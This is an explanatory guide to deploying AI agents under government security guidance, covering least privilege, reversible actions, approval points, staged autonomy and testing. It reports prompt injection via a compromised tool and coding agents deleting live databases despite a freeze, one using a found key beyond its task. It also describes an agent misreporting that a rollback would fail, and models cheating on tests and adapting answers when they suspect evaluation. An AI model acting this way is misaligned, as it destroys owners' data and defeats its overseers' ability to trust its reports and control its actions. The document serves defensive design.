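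The agent's credentials expire when the job ends. An attacker who steals a key that lasts a year may have months to use it, but one who steals a fifteen-minute key has at most fifteen minutes unless they can obtain another. The NCSC also suggests using a proxy, a program that adds the key to each request after the request leaves the agent. The key then never appears in the text the model processes, so a malicious tool cannot trick the model into revealing it. But an attacker who controls the agent can still send requests through the proxy.

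A separate program, which the agencies call a centralised policy decision point, therefore checks every request. In the original design, the organisation checked permissions only at launch. If the program checks only whether the agent may prepare payments, it will also approve the attacker's payment. It should also compare the bank account with a supplier record that the agent cannot edit, and the amount with the original order. If the company's identity system cannot enforce such detailed rules, the company can put them in the payment system.

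The network blocks all connections except those to the contract store, the order database and the exchange-rate service. Rajeev Raghunarayan of the security company Averlon told Information Security Buzz that network access deserves as much attention as identity and permissions. Tests that preceded the NCSC's August post support this. In that government-backed assessment, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC*, researchers found 19 instances, across 10 evaluation runs, in which agents took autonomous actions involving real people or organisations. *Cyber roundup new AI agent risks and how to address them*, from the chartered accountants' institute ICAEW, pointed out that the UK AI Security Institute's testers had given the agents unrestricted access to the open internet, which organisations should not do. Data can still leave through a permitted service. If the agent can email suppliers, for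 example, the email tool should limit who receives the messages.

Finally, the agent and the exchange-rate tool run in separate isolated environments, and the agent cannot write to the logs that record its actions. The NCSC warns that agents may find and exploit weaknesses in such barriers, as OpenAI's models did before they reached Hugging Face. It therefore recommends using several layers of barriers and checking their settings regularly.

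If the attacker takes over the exchange-rate tool in this design, the malicious instruction may still reach the model. The agent may try to change a contract, but it doesn't have permission. If it prepares a payment to the attacker's account, the check blocks the payment because the account is not in the supplier record. If it tries to send contracts to an unknown website, the network blocks the connection. The attacker can still supply a false exchange rate, which could lead the agent to prepare a payment to a real supplier for the wrong amount. The person who approves payments therefore needs to see the rate and its source.

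Limits like these are valuable because a company can set them without knowing how often the agent will fail. Suppose it later lets the agent spend up to £1,000 a day on small purchases by itself, and someone reviews the purchases every seven days. If the payment system enforces the limit, an attack or a mistake can waste at most £7,000 before the next review. No current test could estimate the probability of such a loss as reliably.

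The full redesign takes engineering work that a small firm may not be able to afford. But the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, notes that those who deploy agents can use established controls such as sandboxing and least privilege. Some of these have cheap versions. For example, a small firm can create a separate user account for the agent, with read-only access to one shared folder, and give the agent a prepaid card with a low balance instead of access to the bank account.

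### How the official advice differs

The NCSC's two posts address different situations. The May post is for anyone involved in designing, building or running agents, and recommends tightly bounded pilots with clearly defined tasks. It also advises organisations to decide, before they connect an agent to real systems or data, who owns it, who approves its access, who monitors it, who reviews incidents and who can stop it. These people should be "empowered and incentivised to intervene". Incentives are easy to overlook, but a manager whose bonus depends on the agent's savings has a reason to leave it running.

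The August post is mainly for organisations that build environments for agents with significant autonomy. It is more technical, and the NCSC plans to replace it with formal guidance. Turner describes two four-level scales that a company can use to compare its set-up with the alternatives:

| | Lowest level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|
| Network restrictions | Unrestricted access | No external access, with the model running locally |
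| Isolation of computing | Agent runs alongside other work without isolation | Dedicated hardware, separate from other work |

The highest level does not suit every agent. An agent with no external connections cannot answer customers, and dedicated hardware would be excessive for labelling meeting notes. Reports of the NCSC post differ on when sandboxing is necessary. According to Turner, it says agents should always run in a sandbox, while Infosecurity Magazine reports that it recommends this for higher-risk deployments. A company can satisfy both versions by giving every agent some isolation and adding more as the possible damage grows.

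The August post also recommends writing down "red lines" for the agent, but warns against relying on instructions to enforce them. On long tasks, the harness may compress earlier text to make room, and a constraint can disappear in the process. The NCSC suggests repeating critical instructions and backing them up with technical controls.

Australia's September guidance addresses the problem through the harness, where ASD wants controls against prompt injection, iTnews reported. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) likewise treats the harness as both a technical and a governance layer. For example, a company that does not want an agent to pay new suppliers can give it no payment tool, rather than rely on an instruction that text in a malicious invoice might override.

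Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026, more than three months before the joint guidance. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026), it has four parts: assessing and bounding risks upfront, making humans meaningfully accountable, implementing technical controls and processes, and enabling end-user responsibility. The first part matches the procedure above, in which the organisation sets the limits before it deploys the agent. The fourth gives users more prominence than the joint guidance does, which matters because even a well-restricted document agent causes trouble if an employee pastes confidential files into its folder.

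The framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. The framework covers companies that buy agents as well as those that build them, so a company cannot avoid responsibility by blaming its vendor. Digital Policy Alert's *Updated Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* reports that the authority updated the framework on 20 May 2026.

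### Can an organisation widen access and stay low-risk?

The joint guidance tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, but it also recommends phased deployment "with progressively increasing access and autonomy". It is unclear why agents would need more access if they are always limited to such tasks.

The answer depends partly on whether "low-risk" describes a task before or after the organisation adds controls. Paying suppliers is always high-risk before controls, so on the first reading an agent could never do it. On the second reading, the task may well count as low-risk if the agent can pay only known suppliers, up to £200 at a time. The organisation can then follow both pieces of advice, because better controls allow more tasks to count as low-risk.

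The agencies' wording gives this reading some support. They want mechanisms to ensure that agents approved for low-risk tasks "cannot autonomously progress into higher-risk activities", which still allows people to widen an agent's role. The NCSC goes further in its August post. It accepts that some agents will work in live systems with little human intervention, and recommends extra safeguards where the consequences of failure exceed what the organisation will tolerate.

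Judging a task's risk after accounting for controls is easy to abuse. A manager who wants an agent to approve contracts can list ten controls and declare the task low-risk. To prevent this, the company should count only controls that would still work if the model did the worst thing its access allows. A spending limit in the payment system meets that test, but an instruction to be careful does not, because the model may not follow it.

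### Is the advice too cautious?

The Five Eyes agencies ask organisations to consider alternatives to agents, but they do not make necessity a condition for using agents. The NCSC wrote in May that it was encouraging "responsible, thoughtful, and scalable adoption". Some press coverage made the advice sound stricter. ITPro's *Five Eyes agencies sound alarm over risky agentic AI deployments* summarised it as using agents only where strictly necessary.

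Low-risk work can be worth automating. The NCSC says agents are likely to bring significant benefits, particularly where tasks are repetitive, well understood and low-risk. It gives no figures, but the invoice example suggests that this is often true. The company saved 15 of 25 hours without giving the agent any power to pay, and full autonomy could save at most another ten. The case for low-risk tasks is weaker where the value comes from acting quickly or without a person, as in responding to a cyber attack at night. It is also weaker for companies that have already automated their routine work with ordinary software, because the remaining tasks tend to need judgement.

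Another objection is that the advice comes too late because agents already run in important systems. The agencies open by acknowledging that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, and they treat this as a reason to add controls. Their advice to reduce autonomy and access after failures also applies to agents already in use, but they give no plan for an organisation that started with high-risk work. Such an organisation can work through the procedure backwards by listing what the agent can reach, removing any access that, according to the logs, it has not used in the past few months, and then rating what remains. Removing access that the agent does use may interrupt a service, so someone has to arrange a replacement first.

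Many small firms can still apply the advice before they adopt agents. Australia's National AI Centre found that 43% of small businesses use AI but almost none use agents, according to Dynamic Business' *Six operational guardrails every business needs before handing tasks to AI agents* (November 2026).

The most serious objection is that delay is also risky. Competitors may gain an advantage, staff may use unapproved agents in the meantime, and attackers will not wait for standards to mature. The agencies partly agree. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) encouraged organisations to keep adopting AI to improve their security, and said that agents could become a powerful "force multiplier" for defenders. In its May guidance for security leaders, ASD (2026) also said that AI can significantly improve cyber security, but warned that excessive access, untrusted inputs and automated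 actions without safeguards can open new ways to attack.

In NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*, published in September, Dave Chismon argues that defenders cannot use AI in the same way as attackers but can still do much with agents. One likely reason for the difference is that an attacker loses little if an agent crashes the target's systems, whereas a defender's agent that crashes the defender's own systems causes the outage it was meant to prevent.

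None of these documents estimates the harm caused by delay, which varies widely. For the invoice company, keeping the agent away from payments for six months costs at most £1,500 (60 hours of a clerk's time at £25 an hour). One fraudulent payment could easily cost more, so waiting is sensible. When ransomware is spreading through a hospital's network and locking its files, even ten minutes may matter. The hospital could reasonably let an agent disconnect an infected office laptop at night without asking anyone, since staff can reconnect it in the morning, but not let it disconnect the machines that monitor patients.

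## Making actions reversible and approving the ones that are not

The hospital can let an agent disconnect an office laptop at night because staff can reconnect it in the morning. A reversible action is one whose effects someone can undo fully, in time and at an acceptable cost. ASD and its partners put reversibility ahead of efficiency but do not define it, so an adopter has to judge each kind of action. Four questions are usually enough:

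- Can anyone restore the earlier state?
- How much of it comes back?
- How soon must someone notice the error?
- What does the repair cost?

The table gives typical answers for five actions.

| Action | Restorable? | How completely | Deadline for noticing | Cost of repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing a file that has a version history | Yes | Fully, if nobody has edited it since | While the system keeps old versions | Minutes |
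| Deleting a database | Only from a backup, or during a delay before the deletion takes effect | Everything up to the last backup | Before the backup expires | Hours or days of outage |
| Paying a supplier | Sometimes, if the bank or the recipient cooperates | Anything from nothing to the full sum | Before the recipient moves the money | Staff time and perhaps legal fees |
| Emailing a customer | Not once the customer has read it | A correction can follow, but the customer still knows what the first email said | Seconds or minutes, if the mail program delays sending | Small for a typo, large for a promised discount |
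| Disclosing a secret | A password can be replaced, but a medical record cannot | Fully for a password that nobody has used yet | Before someone copies or uses it | Minutes for a password, no upper limit for other secrets |

The deadline is the easiest of these to overlook. Suppose a storage provider lets customers undo a deletion for 48 hours, and an agent deletes the wrong folder at six o'clock on a Friday evening. The period ends at six on Sunday, before anyone is back at work. On a Tuesday, the same mistake would have taken ten minutes to fix. A company should compare the time it has to undo an action with the longest time its staff normally take to notice an error, including weekends and holidays.

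### Reversible steps with an irreversible result

An agent can also do permanent harm through steps that would each pass all four tests. Suppose a company asks an agent to reduce its storage bill. The agent first cuts how long the system keeps deleted files from 30 days to one, a change anyone could undo. It then moves 4,000 old project files to the bin, which can also be undone. Two days later the files are gone, and changing the setting back does not restore them.

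Actions that affect access can combine in the same way. Suppose one agent gives an outside contractor access to a shared folder, and another agent later saves a customer list there. The company can withdraw the access and move the list, but the contractor may have already downloaded it.

A large number of errors can have the same effect. If correcting one customer record takes three minutes, correcting 4,000 takes 200 hours. Restoring the whole database would be quicker, but it would also erase every correct change staff have made since the error.

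A check that examines one action at a time will miss all of these. The most useful precaution is to keep the means of undoing things out of the agent's reach. A company should treat any change to backups, retention periods, logs or access rights as irreversible, even if the setting itself is easy to change back. ASD and its partners want organisations to hold any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it.

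### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying out a coding agent from Replit. He had declared a freeze on changes to the live system. Nolan (2025) reported in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* that the agent deleted the live database anyway, with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Evidently nothing in the software enforced the freeze.

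The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, would not work. In a post that LatestLY reproduced, Lemkin wrote that "the rollback did work". The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start documentation described a rollback that covers database changes. According to the same documentation, a rollback discards everything done after the saved point, including the user's edits.

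Lemkin got the data back because he did not rely on the agent's answer. He told Nolan that he would have challenged it had he known what he knew by then. Before the agent starts, the owner should find out from the documentation, and preferably from a trial, whether an action can be undone. Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from live ones, improving its rollback and building a mode in which the agent can only plan. The separation probably helps most, because it works even if the agent ignores an instruction.

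In the other case, in April 2026, a coding agent (Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6) deleted the live database of PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental businesses, and the backups stored with it. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, the deletion took a single command and led to a 30-hour outage.

Railway, the company that hosted the database, gave its own account in a post by Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. While trying to fix an unrelated problem, the agent found an access key on the user's machine that gave full control of the Railway account. It used the key to delete the database through Railway's API, the interface programs use to send instructions to the service. A person who deleted the same database on Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo it, but the deletion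 through the API took effect immediately.

Railway at first indicated that it could not recover the data but later restored it, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). The deletion had made the backups look unavailable. Railway also keeps off-site copies in case of hardware failure or natural disaster, though Abdelwahab does not specify whether the data came from these. PocketOS got its data back through its provider's efforts, which it could not have counted on.

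On 1 May, Railway (2026) announced that deletions through the API could now be undone for 48 hours too. This protects the volume, the virtual disk that holds the database, but an agent with the database's password could still delete every record and leave the volume in place. Abdelwahab's claim that the change keeps the problem from happening again is therefore too strong.

Other owners were less lucky. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) describes a case from July in which Claude Opus 5 confused a live environment with a test one, and the backups restored only part of the data. Another agent, which had access to a production server, reportedly erased months of editing on a television series, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*. In all four cases, recovery depended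 on arrangements that existed before the mistake. The cases became known because something dramatic happened, so they can't be used to estimate how often agents delete data.

### Five techniques and where they fail

Drafts and dry runs let a person check an action before it takes effect. An agent can prepare an email without sending it, or a tool can list what a command would change without changing anything. Railway's website collects changes and applies them only when the user confirms. The PocketOS agent used the API, which bypasses this step, so a draft stage protects only the routes that pass through it. Circumstances can also change between the dry run and the real run. A search for inactive customers might match 40 records at noon and 4,000 at midnight, after another program has reset the dates of their last orders. The tool should therefore act on the 40 records the person saw rather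 than repeat the search.

**Snapshots and version history.** A snapshot is a copy of a system at one moment. If a company takes one every night and an agent deletes the database at five in the afternoon, the company can restore the previous night's copy but loses that day's orders. Snapshots are no help if the agent deletes them too, so at least one copy should be in a separate account that the agent has no key for. A company can't be sure it can restore a backup until it has done so. Restoring a snapshot also doesn't reverse anything outside the system, such as a bank payment that has already gone out.

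With **delayed execution**, the system accepts a command but waits before carrying it out, as Railway now does with deletions. This is often the protection that takes the least work, because no one has to attend to it when the agent is right. But it only helps if someone checks the command during the delay, so the system should message a person who will be at work. Delay is also unsuitable for actions that are valuable only if they happen immediately.

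**Compensating actions.** Sometimes nobody can restore the earlier state, but a further action can offset the harm, as a refund offsets a wrong charge. In 1987 Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem applied this idea to databases. They divided a long job, which they called a saga, into smaller steps and gave each step a compensating action. If the job fails at step 4, the system compensates for steps 3, 2 and 1, in that order.

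Suppose a travel agent's software books a flight and a hotel, then finds that no car is available. It cancels the hotel and then the flight. This may not fully restore the earlier state, because the customer may still owe a cancellation fee and the hotel may have turned away another guest. A cancellation can also fail, and some steps, such as disclosing a medical record, cannot be undone at all. It therefore helps to put any irreversible step last, for example by looking for a car before buying a non-refundable flight, so that there is no flight to cancel if no car is available.

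**Spending and volume caps.** A cap can't restore anything, but it limits how much there is to repair if it counts the right thing. PocketOS lost everything to one deletion command, so a limit of ten commands a day would not have helped. A limit on the number of records deleted would have been better, provided the system counted every record on the volume. A cap on each payment also needs a cap on the daily total, or an agent can make fifty payments just below the limit.

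### Why it pays to keep an option open

All of these techniques take time or money, and the company usually doesn't need them because the agent is right. Arrow and Fisher (1974) gave an economic reason for using them anyway in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. They considered an owner who must decide whether to develop a natural area without knowing what it would be worth if preserved. Development can't be undone, but an owner who preserves the area can still develop it later. Keeping that option is valuable in itself if the owner expects to learn more. OECD's *Quasi-option value* defines this as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

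Suppose an agent proposes to delete a company's old project files. Without them, the company saves $1,000 a year in storage. There is a 10% chance that a legal dispute arises next year in which the files would be worth $15,000, and otherwise they are worthless. Over two years, the company has three choices:

- If it deletes the files now, it saves $2,000.
- If it commits to keeping them for both years, the expected value is $1,500 (10% of $15,000).
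- If it waits a year to see whether there is a dispute, and then decides, the expected value is $2,400 (10% of $15,000, plus 90% of the $1,000 it can still save).

A company that compared only the first two would delete the files. Waiting is worth $400 more than deleting, and this difference is the quasi-option value. The result follows from expected values alone, so it holds even if the company is not averse to risk.

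The argument fails if the company learns nothing while it waits. If it still cannot tell after a year whether it will need the files, it has spent $1,000 on storage for no benefit. An organisation that holds back an agent's actions but never examines how they turned out is in the same position, because it never gets the information that would justify its caution. The advice to favour reversibility until standards and evaluation methods mature also assumes that adopters are learning in the meantime.

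It can also fail if waiting does damage. The OECD gives the example of climate change, where delay avoids unrecoverable spending but may allow irreversible warming. Similarly, if keeping the old files for another year carries a 3% chance of a leak that costs $20,000, the value of waiting falls by $600, to $1,800, and the company should delete them now.

Economists have disagreed about how general the result is. *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) explains that the original proofs cover all-or-nothing decisions and cases where benefits rise linearly. Later authors argued that the effect often fails when a decision-maker can choose any amount. Narain and colleagues found that it holds widely even then, and that the two exceptions they identified are probably unimportant in practice. The original proofs therefore apply to the all-or-nothing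 decision of whether to allow a particular deletion, but the theory is less settled for deciding how much independence to give an agent, which is a matter of degree.

The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty justified extra conservation, but much less than ordinary valuation questions did. A company should probably spend more effort finding out what its data is worth than calculating option values.

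### Where approval points belong

Some actions cannot be made reversible. For these, a company can add an approval point, where the agent must wait for a person's consent. ASD and its partners recommend approval where an error would have serious consequences, and give system resets, outgoing network connections and the deletion of critical records as examples. They also say that designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval.

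An invented example shows how few approvals this might take. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a month. Assume that 0.5% are wrong, 0.8% are irreversible, and irreversible actions are no more likely to be wrong than others. A wrong action costs $20 if it is reversible and $50,000 if it is not.

| | Reversible | Irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | 9,920 | 80 |
| Expected errors | 49.6 | 0.4 |
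| Expected cost | about $1,000 | $20,000 |

The 80 irreversible actions account for 95% of the expected loss. If a reviewer takes two minutes over each request and catches 80% of the errors, reviewing those 80 takes under three hours and saves an expected $16,000. Reviewing the other 9,920 takes about 330 hours and saves less than $800, or around $2.40 per hour of review.

In this example, the company can expect 0.4 irreversible errors a month, so about two months in three pass without one. A manager who sees three such months may decide that the approvals are a waste of time, even though the risk hasn't changed. The benefit also depends on sorting the actions correctly. If the company mistakes eight of the 80 irreversible actions for reversible ones, they skip review, and the expected cost is $2,000, twice that of all the reversible errors. The company should treat doubtful cases as irreversible.

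### How people use approvals in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls made by customers' agents. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% of calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, and 73% appeared to involve a person in some way.

Anthropic's own model, Claude, made these estimates by judging each call from its context. The researchers could not always tell real actions from tests, and manual checks showed that Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where version history is normal, so the share of irreversible actions could be much higher for an agent that answers customers. The method also judges each call separately, so it would count both steps that lost the 4,000 project files as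 reversible. The study supports the general pattern that irreversible actions are a small minority, but a company should count how many its own agents take.

Anthropic also studied how people supervise Claude Code, its coding agent, which by default asks for permission before it acts. New users let it run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions. Among users with 750 sessions, this rose to over 40%. Yet experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns (the work between a user's message and the agent's stop), compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions.

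Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and intervening. It concludes that rules requiring approval of every action would create friction "without necessarily producing safety benefits". This is plausible, but the study did not measure whether experienced users prevented more harm. Anthropic acknowledges that they may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. The company also sells the agent, so it has an interest in fewer required approvals.

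Interruption is a reasonable way to supervise reversible work. If a coding agent starts rewriting the wrong file, the user can stop it and restore the old version. Interruption gives little protection against an irreversible action, because the harm may be complete before anyone reacts. Someone watching the PocketOS agent would have had at most nine seconds to stop it. Anthropic's conclusion therefore does not conflict with the joint guidance, which recommends approval for high-impact actions rather than every action.

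### Approval fatigue

People who face many approval requests tend to stop reading them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue and reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts. The security newsletter Resilient Cyber treats that as the headline figure but does not take it to mean that nobody reviews anything.

The 93% acceptance rate is weak evidence of fatigue. If only 0.5% of an agent's actions are wrong, a perfectly attentive reviewer would accept 99.5% of them. The more important number is the share of harmful requests that people accept, which the overall rate does not measure.

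Even so, with a modest amount of reviewer fatigue, asking for more approvals can make a company less safe as well as slower. Suppose the reviewer in the earlier example catches 90% of errors when there are 80 requests a month, but only 30% when there are 10,000. The expected loss is about $14,700 if every action needs approval, but about $3,000 if only the irreversible ones do, even though nobody reviews the rest.

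A company can measure reviewers' attention directly by adding a few fake requests that they ought to reject, such as a payment to a supplier that doesn't exist, and counting how many they approve. It should tell reviewers that it does this, and make sure that approving a fake request has no effect.

An approval request like "Allow database operation?" doesn't give the reviewer enough information to judge. A useful request includes the exact action and target, the number of records or amount of money, and what can be undone afterwards, such as "Permanently delete 4,112 customer records from the live database; the last backup is 19 hours old." The system should take these details from the command itself, not from the agent's description of it, and the approval should cover only that command.

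Anthropic's auto mode replaces most approvals with a second model that checks the agent's actions. The agent can read files and edit those inside the project without this check, partly because version control makes the edits easy to review. The checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot lead it to a bad decision.

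On 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, the checker wrongly blocked 0.4%. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from 9% to 30%. All 52 came from incidents that somebody had noticed, so the checker may do worse on the kind that people overlook.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker recognised the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. For instance, a request to "clean up" proposed code does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history. People can make the same mistake, which is another reason to require consent to a specific command.

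Anthropic does not recommend the mode as a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes systems. It is better suited to actions with moderate stakes, where an error is annoying but repairable. For the few irreversible actions, a company can use both the mode and human review, which helps most if the checker and the human reviewer tend to miss different errors.

### When approval is too slow

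In cyber defence, as with the ransomware at the hospital, there may be no time to ask for approval. The option-value argument also fails here, because delay itself does irreversible damage. The problem is current. *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) reported on 3 December that the US agency had described intrusions across government and critical infrastructure.

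CISA recommends advance authorisation, under which people decide before an attack what defenders may do without asking again. For example, a company could authorise an agent to disconnect any office computer that starts encrypting files in bulk, up to 20 computers an hour, and to alert the on-call engineer each time. A person still makes the decision, but it covers a kind of action rather than a single case.

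Another reply is to choose defensive actions that are easy to undo. Disconnecting a computer, suspending an account and blocking an address are fairly easy to reverse, but wiping a disk is not and may also destroy evidence. Suppose a false alarm costs $25 of an employee's time, while a fifteen-minute delay in responding to a real attack would let it spread to 150 more computers at $500 each, or $75,000 in total. Disconnecting the computer is then worthwhile if the chance of a real attack is above about one in 3,000, so an agent doesn't need to be very reliable to be useful.

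Reconnecting a computer does not make up for a sale lost or a medical dose missed while it was offline. An attacker who knows the rule can also set off false alarms to make the agent shut down the company's own computers, which is a reason to keep the hourly cap even during an emergency. Where both acting and waiting could do permanent harm, the company may have to pay an engineer to be on duty overnight.

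## Testing an agent and widening its autonomy in stages

Every approval point takes somebody's time, so a company will eventually want to remove some of them. ASD and its partners recommend graduated autonomy, which means widening an agent's independence in steps while people continue to oversee it. They don't define the steps or say how much evidence each one needs, so the adopter has to decide both.

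### Five stages for an invoice agent

Suppose the invoice company's agent has so far only collected emails and drafted recommendations. The company now wants it to pay invoices of up to £200 from known suppliers. About 100 of these invoices a month need individual attention. A regular supplier will usually take an overpayment off the next invoice, so most errors can be corrected, and the company decides it can tolerate one wrong payment in 100. The thresholds below are examples chosen to fit that error rate.

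| Stage | Evidence needed to enter | What the agent may do | Reasons to go back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated tests | A named owner, a written list of permitted actions and a working off switch | Process copies of old invoices with a dummy payment system | Any wrong payment: fix the agent and restart the count |
| Observation | 300 test invoices without a wrong payment, plus a set of malicious ones | Read live invoices and record what it would pay | Clearly worse results than in the tests |
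| Proposals | 300 live invoices without a wrong decision | Prepare payments for the clerk to approve or reject | A proposal to pay an unknown account, or a clerk who approves planted fakes |
| Later review | 300 proposals without an error, and a trial recovery of an overpayment | Pay up to £200 per invoice and £1,000 a day, with a clerk checking every payment by the next working day | One payment to a wrong account, four wrong amounts in a month, or a missed review |
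| Sampled review | 1,000 reviewed payments with at most four wrong amounts and none to a wrong account | Make the same payments, with a clerk checking a random tenth and anything unusual | One payment to a wrong account, or an error rate in the sample that points above 1% |

The isolated tests can include cases the company would never want to face in real work, such as an invoice with hidden instructions or a supplier whose bank details changed yesterday. The company can also run the agent on 300 old invoices in a day.

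Observation, often called shadow mode, takes three months at 100 invoices a month and saves no work. But agreement between the clerk and the agent is stronger evidence during observation than at the proposals stage, because the clerk decides each invoice without seeing the agent's answer. A clerk who sees the answer first may lean towards it.

Later review is suitable only for actions that someone can still undo at that point. Payments to new suppliers should stay at the proposals stage, however good the agent's record, because the money may be impossible to recover by the next morning.

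Sampled review saves little time when there are few payments. If checking a payment takes one minute, checking all 100 payments in a month takes under two hours, and checking only ten saves 90 minutes. At this volume, the company could sensibly stay at later review permanently. At 10,000 payments a month, checking only one in ten would save 150 hours.

### How the stages compare with published levels of autonomy

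Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without its user's involvement. They name five levels after the role that remains for the user:

1. An operator plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request.
2. A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent, and can take over at any time.
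3. A consultant gives preferences and expertise when the agent, which now leads, asks for them.
4. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck or needs consent for a consequential action.
5. An observer can read the logs and press an emergency off switch, but has no other control.

At the proposals stage, the invoice agent is already at about level 4, because it does all the planning and the clerk only signs off. At the later review stage, it is close to level 5 for small payments and still at level 4 for the rest. The scale does not distinguish between a clerk who checks every payment afterwards and one who checks a tenth, so it cannot replace the stages, but it does show that all of them are near the top of the range. For work that needs a person's judgement throughout, such as negotiating a contract, it may be right to keep an agent at the lower levels. Feng and colleagues point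 out that more autonomy does not necessarily make an agent better.

A scale in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) fits the stages more closely. Its levels are A0 (observe only), A1 (analyse and recommend), A2 (act after approval), A3 (act within set bounds) and A4 (also delegate to other agents). Proposals are A2, and both review stages are A3. The separate level for delegation is useful because testing an agent does not test the sub-agents it might start.

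The same level number can mean different things on different autonomy scales. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces these scales back to a ten-level scale for controlling undersea equipment, and adopts the levels of Feng and colleagues. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares several scales in use. On one of them, the AI is a consultant to the human at level 2, whereas at Feng's level 3 the human is a consultant to the AI. A contract should therefore list what the agent may do without asking, instead of citing a level.

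Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from agency, the capacity to act, which depends largely on an agent's tools. An agent that can use only a calculator has little agency but may run all day without supervision, while an agent with many tools may ask before every step. This suggests widening only one of the two at a time. If the company removed the clerk's approval and raised the limit to £2,000 in the same week, it could learn little about the new arrangement from its record of small approved payments. If errors then rose, it would not know which change to reverse.

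### What a passed test shows

A passed test shows that one combination of model, instructions and tools performed acceptably on certain cases under certain conditions. Results vary between runs, and also with the wording of the request, the scenario, the tools available and the presence of other agents. ASD and its partners recommend deliberately varying these conditions and testing at several levels of autonomy.

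Five wordings, four kinds of invoice, three sets of tools, and the presence or absence of other agents make 120 combinations. Running 300 trials on each would take 36,000. Testers can instead run 300 trials in total, drawing a combination at random for each. If the agent always fails in just one combination, there is a 92% chance that at least one trial will reveal it. But if it fails there only occasionally, the tests will probably miss it.

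Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation" to find out how much human help an agent needs. The tester first runs the agent alone on a set of tasks. If it does not reach a chosen success rate, the tester repeats the tasks with a person who can approve or reject actions, then with one who also gives advice, and so on. The result is the lowest level of human involvement at which the agent reaches the chosen rate. If the invoice agent gets 99% of test invoices right only when a clerk can reject its proposals, the company should not plan to move it past the proposals stage. Testing every level in full is expensive, so Feng and colleagues suggest starting at the level the tester expects the agent to need and moving up or down from there.

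An agent can also pass a test without doing the task. In tests of hacking ability by the UK's AI Security Institute, models tried to cheat, and the institute treats the rates it detected as lower bounds because its monitor may have missed some attempts. Asking the models was not a reliable check, because they described their behaviour as wrong in fewer than half of the cases, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. An invoice agent might find last year's payment records in the test folder and copy the answers. The company should keep the correct answers where the agent cannot reach them, and read a few successful runs as well as the failures.

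### When the model suspects a test

The AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it pursues the goals people intend. OpenAI has described a similar trend in its own models. A model that notices a test may give the answers its evaluators expect, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

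A model can suspect a test without changing its behaviour, but a tester can no longer easily tell whether the behaviour has changed. Suppose a model behaves perfectly in 500 trials and suspects a test in 96% of them. Only 20 trials are then free of suspicion. By the formula in the next part, 20 clean trials leave room for a failure rate of up to 14%, whereas 500 would rule out anything above 0.6%. If suspicion improves the model's behaviour, the 14% limit is the relevant one, and even that assumes the 20 trials are typical of real work.

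The 96% would be less worrying if the model also suspected a test in most of its ordinary work, because test conditions would then resemble those in use. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models can distinguish evaluation from deployment. In its scenarios, each of four models acts as a research assistant in an AI laboratory, with opportunities to sabotage safety research. Adopters can rarely run such a comparison between evaluation and deployment, because it requires access to the model's reasoning in both settings.

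An agent's suspicion that it is being tested affects some tests more than others. An agent that misreads a blurred invoice will probably misread it whether or not it suspects a test, so tests of ability remain informative. Suspicion makes tests of whether an agent would break a rule when it could get away with it much less informative. An ordinary batch of invoices also looks far less like an alignment evaluation than the institute's scenarios presumably do.

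The company should make test data and tool responses as realistic as possible, since inconsistencies can reveal to the agent that it is being tested. Observing the agent on live invoices is more realistic than any simulation. The company should also not rely on good behaviour in tests for anything the payment system can enforce, such as a ban on paying unknown accounts.

### How many clean trials are enough

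If an agent fails each independent trial with probability p, its chance of completing n trials without a failure is (1 - p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about -3, the bound is close to 3/n.

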